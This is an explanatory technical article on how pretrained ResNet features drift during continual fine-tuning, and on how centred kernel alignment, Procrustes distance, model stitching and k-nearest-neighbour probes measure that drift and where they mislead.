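# How pretrained features drift and lose their specificity during continual fine-tuning

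## What happens when a pretrained network is fine-tuned on one task after another?

Continual fine-tuning means taking a neural network already trained on one dataset and training it further on a sequence of new tasks. The initial training is called pretraining. The dataset and classes used in pretraining are the source task, and the new tasks form the task stream. Pretraining is popular because labelled images are expensive, and a network that has learned from a large collection of photographs needs fewer new ones to learn, say, bird species. But learning the task stream changes the network, and it gets worse at the source task.

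Boschini, Bonicelli and colleagues studied a typical case in *Transfer without Forgetting* (2022). They pretrained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of the ImageNet photo collection. They then trained it on Split CIFAR-100, which presents the 100 classes of another image dataset one group at a time. They concluded that the network "swiftly and catastrophically" forgot the pretraining task.

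The network is trained to minimise its expected classification error over the N tasks of the stream, which do not include the source task it was pretrained on. This goal neither rewards nor penalises keeping the old ability. Any change in performance on the source task is a side effect of learning the others, so researchers have to measure it separately.

### Forgetting and replay

The general phenomenon is catastrophic forgetting, the rapid and drastic loss of what a network learned earlier when it trains on something new. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) traces its mechanism and history. Training on a new task adjusts the network's weights to lower the error on that task, which probably moves them away from the values that suited the old one. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen in 1989, and Roger Ratcliff in 1990, trained simple networks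 on two sets of data in turn and found drastic forgetting after even a little training on the second. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the damage would be mild, because the many small adjustments might mostly cancel out. McCloskey and Cohen called the forgetting catastrophic because people forget far less in comparable conditions.

The same network can learn both tasks if it trains on them with the examples interleaved, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting. Companies often rely on this when new data arrive by retraining the whole network from scratch on all the data, old and new, which is expensive.

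How much a network appears to forget depends on what it has to do at test time. In task-incremental learning, the network is told which task each test image belongs to and chooses only among that task's classes. In class-incremental learning, it has to choose among all the classes it has seen so far. In an example from Van de Ven and colleagues, a network first learns to tell pianos from guitars, then saxophones from violins. The task-incremental setting tests only those two distinctions. In the class-incremental setting, the network also has to tell a guitar from a violin, although it never trained on the two together.

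Accuracy can be much higher when the task is identified for each image. Boschini and colleagues took a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it, with no safeguard against forgetting, on ten other classes that arrived in five pairs. Its final class-incremental accuracy was 19.76%, close to the 20% it would score by getting every image of the last pair right and every other image wrong. When the pair was identified for each image, accuracy was 84.05%, where guessing gives 50%. The network could therefore still tell the members of most pairs apart, and much of the apparent total loss in the first figure was a failure to choose between pairs. On Split CIFAR-100 after pretraining on Tiny ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 9.55% and 73.50%, though the learning rate differed between the two settings in that experiment.

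Experience replay is perhaps the most widely used remedy. The developer keeps a small buffer of examples from earlier in the stream and mixes them into later training, as a cheap approximation to interleaving. At each step the network sees some current images and some stored ones, and training lowers the sum of two errors:

total loss = loss on current examples + loss on replayed examples

Sometimes the developer weights one term more heavily. Boschini and colleagues fill their method's buffer by reservoir sampling, which gives every example seen so far in the stream the same chance of being stored. Even a small buffer helps a good deal. On Split CIFAR-100, plain replay with 500 stored images raised class-incremental accuracy from 9.55% to 31.30%, and storing 2,000 images raised it to 46.80%. Training on all the classes at once gave 75.20%.

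All of those stored images come from the stream. Ordinary replay stores nothing from the source task, so it protects the first stream task while the network learns the fifth, but gives the source task no direct protection. This is partly because people who fine-tune a downloaded network may not have the data it was pretrained on. Boschini and colleagues gave some of the buffer to Tiny ImageNet images in a separate test, but they measured drift in a network trained with ordinary replay, which did not revisit its source data.

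### The parts of a ResNet-18

To find where the loss occurs, we can first divide the network into two broad parts. The backbone turns an image into features, and the head, a final layer, turns those features into one score per class. The two usually train together, but Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) point out in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* that it helps to think of them as separate.

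A pretrained network needs a new head for the stream because the stream's classes differ from those of the source task. Developers commonly discard the old head, which leaves no way to measure the network's output accuracy on the source task. Even if they keep it, the backbone's features will have changed since the head was trained on them. A low score could then mean that the backbone has lost information about the source task, or only that the old head no longer matches the features.

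The backbone of a ResNet-18 consists mostly of convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across its input and computes one number at each position. The resulting map of numbers is a channel, and a layer with 64 filters produces 64 channels. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced the design, which groups convolutions into residual blocks. If x is the input to a block, the output is

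y = F(x) + x

where F stands for two 3×3 convolutions, each followed by a normalisation step, with a simple nonlinearity between them. A second nonlinearity follows the addition. The "+ x" is a shortcut that carries the input past the convolutions, so that the block only has to learn a correction to it. Eight such blocks form four stages of two blocks each, and the code and papers call these stages Layer 1 to Layer 4. The 18 in the name counts the first convolution, the 16 convolutions inside the blocks, and the head.

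Kaiming He and colleagues designed the network for ImageNet crops of 224×224 pixels. Its first convolution, with 7×7 filters, and the pooling step that follows shrink the image fourfold in each direction before Layer 1. That is too much for a 32×32 image, which would be reduced to a single point by Layer 4. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes the usual adaptation, which is to use 3×3 filters in the first convolution and remove the pooling step. Boschini and colleagues built their code on Mammoth, a continual learning library, and the ResNet documented in Mammoth's *Backbones* uses the 3×3 version by default.

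The table shows how a 32×32 image passes through the adapted network, using the dimensions that *Episodic looking* (Rawlinson and Kowadlo, 2026) gives for its network. The weight counts follow from those dimensions and include the shortcut convolutions, but not the few normalisation parameters.

| Part | Output (channels × height × width) | Numbers per image | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 64 × 32 × 32 | 65,536 | 1,728 |
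| Layer 1 | 64 × 32 × 32 | 65,536 | 147,456 |
| Layer 2 | 128 × 16 × 16 | 32,768 | 524,288 |
| Layer 3 | 256 × 8 × 8 | 16,384 | 2,097,152 |
| Layer 4 | 512 × 4 × 4 | 8,192 | 8,388,608 |
| Average pooling | 512 | 512 | none |
| Head | one score per class | one per class | 512 per class |

From Layer 2 on, each stage halves the height and width of its input and doubles the number of channels. The pooling step then averages each of the 512 final channels over its 4×4 positions, and the head receives only those 512 averages. Layer 4 holds about three quarters of the network's convolution weights.

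### A layer's parameters and its representation

The last two columns of the table count parameters and activations, and a network can drift in either. A layer's parameters are its weights, which don't depend on the input image. Its representation is the set of activations, or output numbers, that it produces for a fixed set of inputs. For 1,000 images, the representation in Layer 4 is a grid of 1,000 rows and 8,192 columns.

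Parameters and representations can each drift without the other. Suppose a layer doubles its input. If training alters an earlier layer so that this input rises from 3 to 5, the output rises from 6 to 10, although the layer's own weight is still 2. Conversely, if an input channel is zero for every image in the set, the weights that read that channel can change a lot without affecting the activations. Parameter drift in Layer 4 is therefore weak evidence about what Layer 4 computes, and representation drift in Layer 4 may come from changes in Layer 2.

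Boschini and colleagues sometimes conflate changes in parameters with changes in activations. They write of "limited parameter variations" in most layers of the pretrained network, but they plotted a quantity based on centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar two representations of the same inputs are. Their evidence is therefore about activations on particular images, and a layer's responses to source images can change greatly while its responses to other images hardly change.

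### General and specific features

Even before ResNets, researchers thought that early layers compute features useful for almost any image task, while late layers compute features specific to one task. Networks trained on photographs nearly always learn first-layer filters that detect edges or blobs of colour, whatever the dataset. The output layer has one unit for each class, so it is specific to its task. Features therefore have to change from general to specific somewhere in between.

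Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, tried to locate where in a network features change from general to task-specific. They defined the generality of features learned on task A as the extent to which those features can be used for another task B. They split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each. Then they copied the first n layers of the A network, froze them, added randomly initialized layers on top, and trained the new layers on B. If the resulting network did as well as one trained entirely on B, the first n layers were general, at least for B. They repeated this for every n from 1 to 7.

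Because a shortfall could have another cause, they ran a control in which they copied n layers from the B network itself, froze them, and retrained the rest on B. Although the copied features had been learned on B, accuracy dropped when the network was split near the middle, most of all at layers 4 and 5. Neighbouring layers had apparently adapted to each other in ways that the new upper layers could not relearn alone.

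Yosinski and colleagues found that layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy fell slightly at layer 3 and more clearly from layer 4 to layer 7. Broken co-adaptation caused most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, and specificity was the main cause only at layers 6 and 7. Accuracy also fell more when the tasks were less similar. By the final transferred layer, the drop was 8% for the random halves but 25% when one half held man-made objects and the other natural ones.

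Yosinski and colleagues also trained networks in which the copied layers kept learning. These networks did slightly better on B than networks trained on B alone, by 1.6% on average, and the longer total training did not explain the gain. Something from A therefore persisted through 450,000 further training steps. But the networks were tested only on B, so the gain is no evidence that they could still classify A. The study also covered only one older architecture and a single change of task. It gives good reason to expect early and late layers to behave differently during continual fine-tuning, but it did not test that.

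In this tradition, features are specific to A when they are tuned to A and transfer poorly to B. The literature on forgetting uses the word differently. When Boschini and colleagues report that features "become less specific for past tasks", they mean that the features no longer separate the classes of those tasks as well. Hess and colleagues similarly describe forgotten features as leaving past classes "less separable".

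A feature can easily be specific in one sense and general in the other. ImageNet has 13 classes of cat, from tabbies to cheetahs, and a random split puts six or seven in each half. A feature in the A network that responds to spotted fur would help separate the leopards in A from the lions, so it would be specific to A in the second sense. It would probably also help with the jaguars in B, which would make it general in the first sense. The opposite case matters more for drift. A late layer that adapts to the newest task in a stream may stop separating the source classes without becoming any more general, because it is now tuned to the new task.

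A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) probe measures specificity in the second sense. It predicts a source image's label from the labels of the nearest images in a layer's feature space, so it scores well when images of the same source class lie close together, even if the features are no use for another task.

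## How does centred kernel alignment measure a layer's drift, and when does it mislead?

The simplest measure of a layer's drift is the difference between its activations on the same images before and after fine-tuning, but this also counts changes that hardly matter. If every activation doubled, the measured drift would be large, although halving the next layer's weights would cancel the effect.

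CKA compares the relations between images, so the score is high if images that produced similar activations before fine-tuning still do afterwards. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) adapted it from earlier work on kernel methods, and it is now a standard tool for comparing networks.

### From activations to a score

The matrix X holds a layer's features for n images before fine-tuning, with one row per image and one column per feature. Y holds the features for the same images, in the same order, after fine-tuning. X and Y must have the same number of rows but can have different numbers of columns, so CKA can also compare layers of different sizes.

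An invented layer with two features processes four images, two from each of two classes. The table gives the features' activations before fine-tuning and after two possible changes. The first change divides the first feature's activations by ten, and the second swaps the two features.

| Image | Class | Before | First feature shrinks | Features swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (3, 1) | (0.3, 1) | (1, 3) |
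| 2 | A | (3, −1) | (0.3, −1) | (−1, 3) |
| 3 | B | (−3, 1) | (−0.3, 1) | (1, −3) |
| 4 | B | (−3, −1) | (−0.3, −1) | (−1, −3) |

To compute CKA, we first centre the grids, which means subtracting from each column its own mean. Here the means are already zero.

Next we measure how similar each pair of images is within each grid by taking the dot product of their activations, which means multiplying them feature by feature and adding the results. The grid XXᵀ holds the dot product for every pair. Before fine-tuning, images 1 and 2 have a dot product of 3×3 + 1×(−1) = 8, while images 1 and 3 have −8, so the layer groups the images by class. After the first feature shrinks, images 1 and 2 have −0.91 and images 1 and 3 have 0.91, so the layer now groups images from different classes.

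We then multiply the two grids of similarities entry by entry and add up the products. The total is large when the same pairs of images are similar in both grids. Kornblith and colleagues use the fact that this total equals ‖YᵀX‖²_F, the squared Frobenius norm of YᵀX, which is the sum of its squared entries. This form is convenient when there are few features and many images, because YᵀX has an entry for each pair of features and is then much smaller than the grids of similarities.

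Finally, we divide by the size of each grid of similarities:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two grids of similarities, and it runs from 0 to 1. For the shrunken feature, XᵀX has 36 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √(36² + 4²) = 36.22. YᵀY has 0.36 and 4 on its diagonal, so its norm is 4.02. YᵀX has 3.6 and 4, whose squares add up to 28.96. CKA is therefore 28.96 / (36.22 × 4.02), or about 0.20.

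Centring keeps a mean shared by all the images from dominating the score. If we added 10 to the second feature of every image, both before and after fine-tuning, the relations between the images would stay the same. But without centring, the score for the shrunken feature would be 0.996 instead of 0.20, because the shared 10 would outweigh the differences between images. Activations in an image network usually share a large mean, since the nonlinearity after each block sets negative values to zero.

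The "kernel" in CKA is a function that scores how alike two inputs are. The dot product is the linear kernel, but CKA can use others. For any kernel, the comparison of the two centred grids, divided by (n − 1)², is called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). CKA is HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)), where K and L are the two grids of similarities. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a kernel based on distances between images, but it gave similar results in most of their experiments, and most later work uses the linear version.

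*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) applied CKA to forgetting, but its printed formula squares both norms in the denominator. This must be a slip, because a representation compared with itself would then score 1/‖XᵀX‖²_F instead of 1. For the four images, that score is less than 0.001.

### What the score ignores

CKA stays the same if we rotate or reflect either representation, reorder its features, or multiply all its features by the same positive number. Rotations, reflections and reorderings leave the dot products between images unchanged, and the division in the last step cancels the scaling.

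In this example, CKA doesn't show whether the old head still works. Suppose the head assigned an image to class A if its first feature was positive and to class B if it was negative, which was right for all four images. Swapping the two features is a reordering, so CKA stays at 1, but the head now gets images 2 and 3 wrong. Its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing. With the shrunken feature instead, CKA falls to 0.20, but the head still gets all four images right.

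Ignoring the order of features makes sense for comparing networks trained from different random starting weights, as Kornblith and colleagues intended, because nothing makes such networks put the same feature in the same channel. But when the comparison is between two snapshots of one network, a change in order affects any later layer that hasn't changed with it.

Some invertible linear maps change the CKA score. For example, shrinking one feature lowers it, even though a new linear classifier could easily reverse the change. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity for two reasons. First, any measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives the same score for every pair of representations once there are at least as many features as images, provided that the images' activations are linearly independent. Layer 1 of the adapted ResNet-18 has 65,536 features, so such a measure would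 need more than 65,536 images to be useful there. Second, gradient descent learns faster from features that vary more, so later training would learn more slowly from a feature that has shrunk tenfold, even though the information is still there.

They also tested their choice of measure by training ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network from different starting weights and, for each layer of one copy, looking for the most similar layer of another. A match was correct if both layers were at the same depth. Matches were correct 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and at most 15.1% with measures based on canonical correlation analysis, which looks for the combinations of features that correlate best.

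In another experiment, Kornblith and colleagues made a network too deep by repeating its layers eight times. Measured by CKA, more than half of the network produced representations very similar to the last layer's. They also tested the layers more directly by training a classifier on each one in turn. The classifiers stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so CKA had correctly indicated that the later layers were adding nothing.

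### Measuring parameter drift

The formula for CKA doesn't contain the weights, so it can't measure parameter drift. Suppose the four images reach our invented layer as the pairs of numbers in the "Before" column, and the layer passes them on unchanged. Its weights are then (1, 0) for the first output and (0, 1) for the second. Shrinking the first feature changes one weight from 1 to 0.1. Swapping the features changes all four weights by 1 each, which is a larger change in the weights but leaves CKA at 1.

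The simplest measure of parameter drift is the distance between the old weights W₀ and the new weights W:

distance = ‖W − W₀‖_F

The Frobenius distance from the original weights W₀ is 0.9 for the shrunken feature and 2 for the swap. This distance grows with the number of weights, so it compares layers of different sizes poorly. Layer 4 of a ResNet-18 has about 57 times as many weights as Layer 1, so if every weight in both moved by the same amount, Layer 4's distance would be about 7.5 times as large. Dividing by ‖W₀‖_F gives the change relative to the layer's original size, which is 0.64 for the shrunken feature and 1.41 for the swap. Dividing by the square root of the number of weights gives the typical change per weight.

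Even a relative distance can mislead in a ResNet, because a normalisation step after each convolution rescales every channel to a standard spread. If training doubled all the weights in a convolution, the relative distance would be 1, but the output after normalisation would be practically the same. The cosine similarity between W and W₀ is unaffected by this kind of scaling, so it is a useful addition.

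### More features than images

Unrelated representations should score close to 0, but ordinary CKA often scores them higher. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared a 1,024-by-1,024 grid of random numbers with other random grids that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, although all the numbers were independent.

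The diagonal of each similarity grid holds each image's dot product with itself, which is always positive. With many random features, the dot products between different images are small by comparison, because positive and negative terms cancel. Both grids then consist mostly of a large diagonal, so they resemble each other whatever the images are.

Murphy and colleagues give an approximate formula for the score of two unrelated random representations. If both have p features and there are n images, it simplifies to p / (p + n + 1). The next table applies the formula to the ResNet-18 for 32×32 images, with each layer's output flattened into one row of numbers per image.

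| Layer | Features | Score for unrelated features, 1,000 images | Score for unrelated features, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 65,536 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2 | 32,768 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Layer 3 | 16,384 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Layer 4 | 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| After average pooling | 512 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

These figures are inferred from the formula, not measured in a real network. Features in a real network are correlated, so they behave like a smaller number of independent ones and the bias should be weaker. Still, on these figures, if fine-tuning completely scrambled Layers 1 and 4, Layer 1 would score 0.87 with 10,000 images while Layer 4 would score 0.45. Ordinary CKA can therefore exaggerate the contrast between stable early layers and drifting late ones.

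We can check for this bias with little extra compute by averaging each channel over its positions before computing CKA. Layer 1 then has only 64 features and Layer 4 has 512, so the bias is now larger in Layer 4. If a contrast between early and late layers appears both with and without the averaging, it probably has another cause.

The same problem may explain a result from language models. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) compares how the language model DeepSeek-V3 represents English sentences and their Italian translations, using CKA and two measures based on nearest neighbours. When the representations of the last 20 tokens (pieces of text) were averaged, the three measures gave compatible profiles across the layers. When they were instead joined end to end, which gives 20 times as many features, CKA was very high in the first layers but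 the other two measures were not.

The remedy is a debiased estimator of HSIC, which leaves out the diagonals and corrects for their absence:

HSIC = [ tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1) / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

Here K̃ and L̃ are the two grids of similarities with their diagonals set to zero, and 1 is a column of ones. The term tr(K̃L̃) is the same entry-by-entry comparison as before, and the other two terms replace the centring. Debiased CKA uses this HSIC in the usual ratio. In the experiment with random numbers, it stayed near 0 throughout. It can be negative. For the shrunken feature in the four-image example it is −0.33, though four images are too few for a reliable estimate.

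Murphy and colleagues also recommend shuffling the images in one of the grids as a control, so that the rows no longer correspond. They compared a ResNet-18's activations with brain scans of people looking at the same 720 images. Ordinary CKA was nearly as high with the scans in the wrong order as in the right one. Debiased CKA was positive for some brain areas with the scans in the right order, but fell to about 0 when they were shuffled. In a study of drift, if Layer 1 scored 0.8 with shuffled images, an unshuffled score of 0.9 would be much weaker evidence of similarity than it seems.

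Using more images reduces the bias, but it's easy to stop adding them too early. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA between pairs of vision models was stable across random subsets of 10,000 ImageNet images, or 10 per class. CKA with a narrow distance-based kernel, which depends mainly on close neighbours, still varied slightly more, even with 30,000 images. But stable scores can all be too high, because subsets of the same size have the same bias.

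Memory also limits the number of images, because flattened Layer 1 activations for 10,000 images contain about 655 million numbers. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes a way to estimate CKA from small batches, again with the diagonals set to zero. Zeroing them is essential here because, with the ordinary estimator and batches of 256 images, the formula above gives unrelated Layer 1 features a score of 0.996, and averaging over more batches wouldn't lower it.

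CKA values are often hard to compare between papers because researchers use the name for several different calculations. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, examined five code packages and found 12 versions of CKA, which differed in the kernel, the estimator of HSIC and the final scoring. These versions gave widely varying scores on the same pair of datasets, and no simple rescaling converted one into another. *RL's Razor* (2025), a paper on forgetting, defines a related measure that counts only pairs of images that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both representations.

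Researchers often use 1 − CKA as a distance, but over a stream of tasks, the distance from start to finish can exceed the sum of the distances for each task. If the grid of similarities turns by 30 degrees during the first task and by another 30 in the same direction during the second, the distance is 0.13 for each task but 0.50 from start to finish. Some researchers instead use the angle itself, the arccosine of CKA, because the angle from start to finish never exceeds the sum of the angles for each task.

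### Small features and distant images

Debiasing doesn't change which features count most. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA weights each direction in the activations by how much the images vary along it. In the four-image example, the first feature accounts for 1,296 of the 1,312 units in ‖XᵀX‖²_F, or nearly 99%. If fine-tuning set the second feature to zero, CKA would still be 0.994. A head that separates A from B would be unaffected, but a head that had to separate images 1 and 3 from images 2 and 4 would lose the only feature that distinguishes them.

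Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, looked for this weakness in the language model BERT. They took the activations of its last layer and deleted their principal components (directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them), starting with the smallest. After each deletion they trained a linear classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted a measure as detecting the damage once the distance it gave between the original and reduced activations exceeded the distance it gave between two BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights.

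CKA reached its threshold when 97% of the components had been deleted. By then the classifier's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The orthogonal Procrustes distance, an older measure, reached its threshold when about 85% had been deleted and accuracy was 70%.

The Procrustes distance rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

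distance = ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖YᵀX‖_*

where ‖·‖_* is the sum of a grid's singular values, the amounts by which it stretches space in different directions. If we first scale each representation so that its norm is 1, the distance runs from 0 to 2. The next table compares it with CKA on the four images. The old head separates A from B by the sign of the first feature.

| Change to the four images | CKA | Procrustes distance | Old head's accuracy |
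|---|---|---|---|
| First feature shrinks tenfold | 0.20 | 0.85 | 100% |
| Features swap | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Second feature disappears | 0.994 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Image 4 moves very far to the left | 0.37 | 0.85 | 100% |

The Procrustes distance responds more than CKA to the loss of the small feature, but, like CKA, it is unaffected by the swap. When Ding and colleagues deleted components from BERT, Procrustes tracked changes in classifier accuracy more closely than CKA did, with a rank correlation of 0.86 against 0.75. On small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, however, the two measures performed similarly. When the representations came from different layers, the rank correlations with accuracy on CIFAR-100 were 0.49 for Procrustes and 0.51 for CKA. Neither was much use for predicting how well the ResNets would handle corrupted images. The case for preferring Procrustes is therefore weaker for networks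 like the one Boschini and colleagues studied than for BERT.

In the last row of the table, a single image has moved far from the others. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens to linear CKA when some of the images move a very long way together and the rest stay put. The score approaches

ρ / (1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / s × √d

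where ρ is the fraction of images that stay put, m is their average position before the move, s is the average squared length of all the activations, and d is the effective number of dimensions in which they vary. The direction of the move makes no difference.

For a single outlier we can set ρ to 1/n, because once we centre the grids, moving one image is the same as moving all the others the opposite way. With four images the limit is 0.37. With 10,000 images and an effective dimension of 100, the limit is about 0.001 if the outlier's original length was typical, so moving one image can in principle bring the score close to zero while the other 9,999 stay where they were.

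In practice, an outlier has to be extreme to lower CKA much. Davari and colleagues tested a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 and had to move one image a long way before CKA dropped much.

Moving a whole class is more relevant to fine-tuning, because training on new tasks could plausibly push one group of images away from the rest. Davari and colleagues fitted linear boundaries between the CIFAR-10 classes in the layer before the output, then moved one class in a direction that crossed none of them. CKA between the original and shifted representations soon fell to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier labelled both with over 90% accuracy.

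The effect isn't always so strong. If we move all of class B far to the left in the four-image example, CKA stays at 0.99, because the difference between the two classes already dominates the representation.

Davari and colleagues also trained networks to change their CKA scores while keeping their outputs the same. The scores between all pairs of layers form a map, and the researchers could make all the layers look similar to each other, make them all look different, or make the map resemble a Christmas tree or a goblin. With linear CKA, none of these changes lowered the original network's 85.9% accuracy by more than 0.6 percentage points. In one altered network, training had pushed some images of a single class away from all the others, much as the theorem would suggest.

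A network's CKA map shows a goblin only if someone deliberately trains it to, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of the problematic changes may not arise in many applications. Their results show that a low score can coexist with unchanged behaviour, but not how often this happens after ordinary fine-tuning. They recommend using several measures and plotting the activations, which should reveal an outlier or a displaced class. The Procrustes distance alone isn't enough, since the table shows that it also rises sharply when one image moves.

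### Testing drift by joining two networks

CKA and Procrustes compare only the geometry of activations, so they can't determine whether later layers could still use those activations. Model stitching tests this directly. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) took the lower layers of one trained network and the upper layers of another and joined them with a linear layer plus a constant offset, training only this joining layer. If the combined network classifies images well, the upper layers can use the lower layers' features after a simple linear adjustment.

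This worked surprisingly well for networks with the same architecture but different starting weights. ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-10 kept nearly all their accuracy at most joins, and the worst join, after the first convolution, kept 80% of it. But Csiszárik and colleagues found that CKA could differ between joins that performed equally well. They also cite a continual-learning experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues in which CKA stayed constant while accuracy on earlier tasks fell drastically.

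One of their comparisons helps explain the disagreement. Besides training the joining layer to classify images, they computed the linear map that brought the two sets of activations as close together as possible. The combined networks did much worse with this map, and at several layers their accuracy collapsed. The small remaining difference in the activations evidently mattered a lot to the layers above, but a score based on overall geometry gives it little weight.

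Leaving out the joining layer can be better for studying forgetting. Kalb and Beyerer (2022) did this in *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation*, using a network that labels each pixel of an image. They passed first-task images through the updated network's lower layers and fed the activations straight into the old network's upper layers. Any loss of accuracy then comes from drift that the old upper layers can't handle.

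In the four-image example, this test would give 100% for the shrunken feature and 50% for the swap. Stitching with a trained joining layer would give 100% for both, since a linear map can undo either change. The direct test is stricter because the old layers must work on the new activations as they are, whereas stitching lets them work after a linear correction. The direct test only makes sense because the two networks are snapshots of the same one.

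Stitching can also overstate similarity. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) discuss how ordinary stitching can successfully join networks that solve the same task using different visual cues, making them look alike. They instead train the joining layer on artificial images, constructed to produce almost the same activations in the first network as real images do. If the second network depends on cues that the first ignores, the artificial images won't preserve those cues, and the mismatch becomes visible. After fine-tuning, a successful stitch on the source task therefore doesn't prove that the updated network still recognises the source classes the same way as before.

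### High scores in the early layers

*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) shows how little CKA can vary in the early layers of ResNet-18s. It compares networks that had supposedly unlearned one CIFAR-10 class with a network retrained without that class. Unlearning aims to remove a class from a trained network without retraining it from scratch. In the first three of the four layers examined, CKA stayed near 0.9 for all but two unlearning methods, which scored clearly lower and also damaged the network. Even the original network, which had unlearned nothing, scored about 0.9 in those layers.

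The scores varied much more in the last layer. On images of the class to be forgotten, the original network had an average score of 0.58 when compared with a set of retrained networks. The unlearned networks ranged from 0.02 to 0.63.

These early scores could be correct, since all the networks began from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100 and their early layers may have hardly changed. But the comparison used only one retrained network, and Yong and colleagues call it qualitative. The formula in their paper also leaves out centring. If their code did too, the shared mean of the activations would have raised the scores.

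Other evidence suggests that a high early-layer score doesn't guarantee similar features. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels and one that wasn't trained at all. CKA between their early layers was fairly high, but their filters looked completely different, and linear classifiers performed better on some networks' features than on others'. Kornblith and colleagues, however, found that trained networks were much less similar to untrained ones than to each other. The two studies used different networks, so the result may depend on the architecture, but a score of 0.9 in Layer 1 could still be much weaker evidence of stability than the same score in Layer 4.

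One solution is to compare each layer's score with the variation between networks that ought to be equivalent. Yong and colleagues retrained ten networks from different random seeds. In the last layer, on images of the missing class, pairs of these networks had CKA scores of about 0.78 to 0.84, so an unlearned network that scored 0.52 was well outside the normal variation. A study of drift could pretrain a second network on the source task with a different seed. If CKA between the two pretrained networks were 0.7 in Layer 4, a fine-tuned network that scored 0.7 against its own starting point would differ from that starting point about as much as the two pretrained networks differ from each other.

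This makes the score easier to interpret, but it still doesn't measure how much information the layer holds about the classes. Yong and colleagues trained new linear classifiers on the last layer's frozen features. With features from the retrained networks, the classifiers recognised 45% of images from the missing class. With features from SCRUB, an unlearning method, they recognised 46%, although SCRUB's CKA with the retrained networks was only 0.52. Another method, POUR-P, had a higher CKA of 0.63, but the classifiers recognised 83% of the images. CKA therefore rated POUR-P as closer than SCRUB to a network that had never seen the class, even though POUR-P's features kept much more information about it.

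## How does a k-nearest-neighbour probe show what a layer still encodes about the source data?

A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) probe shows whether a layer still separates the source classes, which CKA can't show because it doesn't use labels. The probe predicts each source image's label from the labels of its nearest neighbours in the layer. If pictures of school buses still lie close to pictures of other school buses, the probe labels them correctly even if the network's old head no longer works.

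Boschini and colleagues ran this probe alongside CKA. Its falling accuracy on Tiny ImageNet is their evidence that the pretrained features became less specific.

### Running the probe

Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, each with 500 training images and 50 labelled validation images. The 100,000 training images can serve as the reference set, and the probe then classifies the 10,000 validation images. For one layer, the steps are:

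1. Freeze the network at a checkpoint, including the running averages in its normalisation steps.
2. Pass every reference image through it and store the layer's activations with the image's label.
3. Pass a validation image through it and compute the distance from its activations to each stored set.
4. Take a vote among the k nearest reference images.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for all the validation images and count the correct votes.

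Doing this for each stage of a ResNet-18, before the stream and after each of ten tasks, gives 44 scores. Guessing would give 0.5%.

In the four-image example, the probe classifies each image by its single nearest neighbour among the other three. Before fine-tuning, image 1 is 2 away from image 2, which is also in class A, and 6 away from image 3, which is in class B. Every image is closest to the other image in its class, so accuracy is 100%. After the first feature shrinks tenfold, image 1 is still 2 away from image 2 but only 0.6 away from image 3. Every image is now closest to one from the other class, so accuracy is 0%.

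The reference activations have to come from the same checkpoint as the new ones. If we kept the old reference activations after the two features swapped places, images 2 and 3 would be closest to stored images of the wrong class, and accuracy would be 50%, the same as the old head's. With reference activations from the new checkpoint, the swap leaves every distance unchanged and accuracy stays at 100%.

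It is also better to classify images that the network never trained on. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) relates its results to earlier evidence that late layers memorise training examples. Classifying the training images could therefore make the pretrained network's late layers look better than they are, and exaggerate the fall in the probe's accuracy after fine-tuning.

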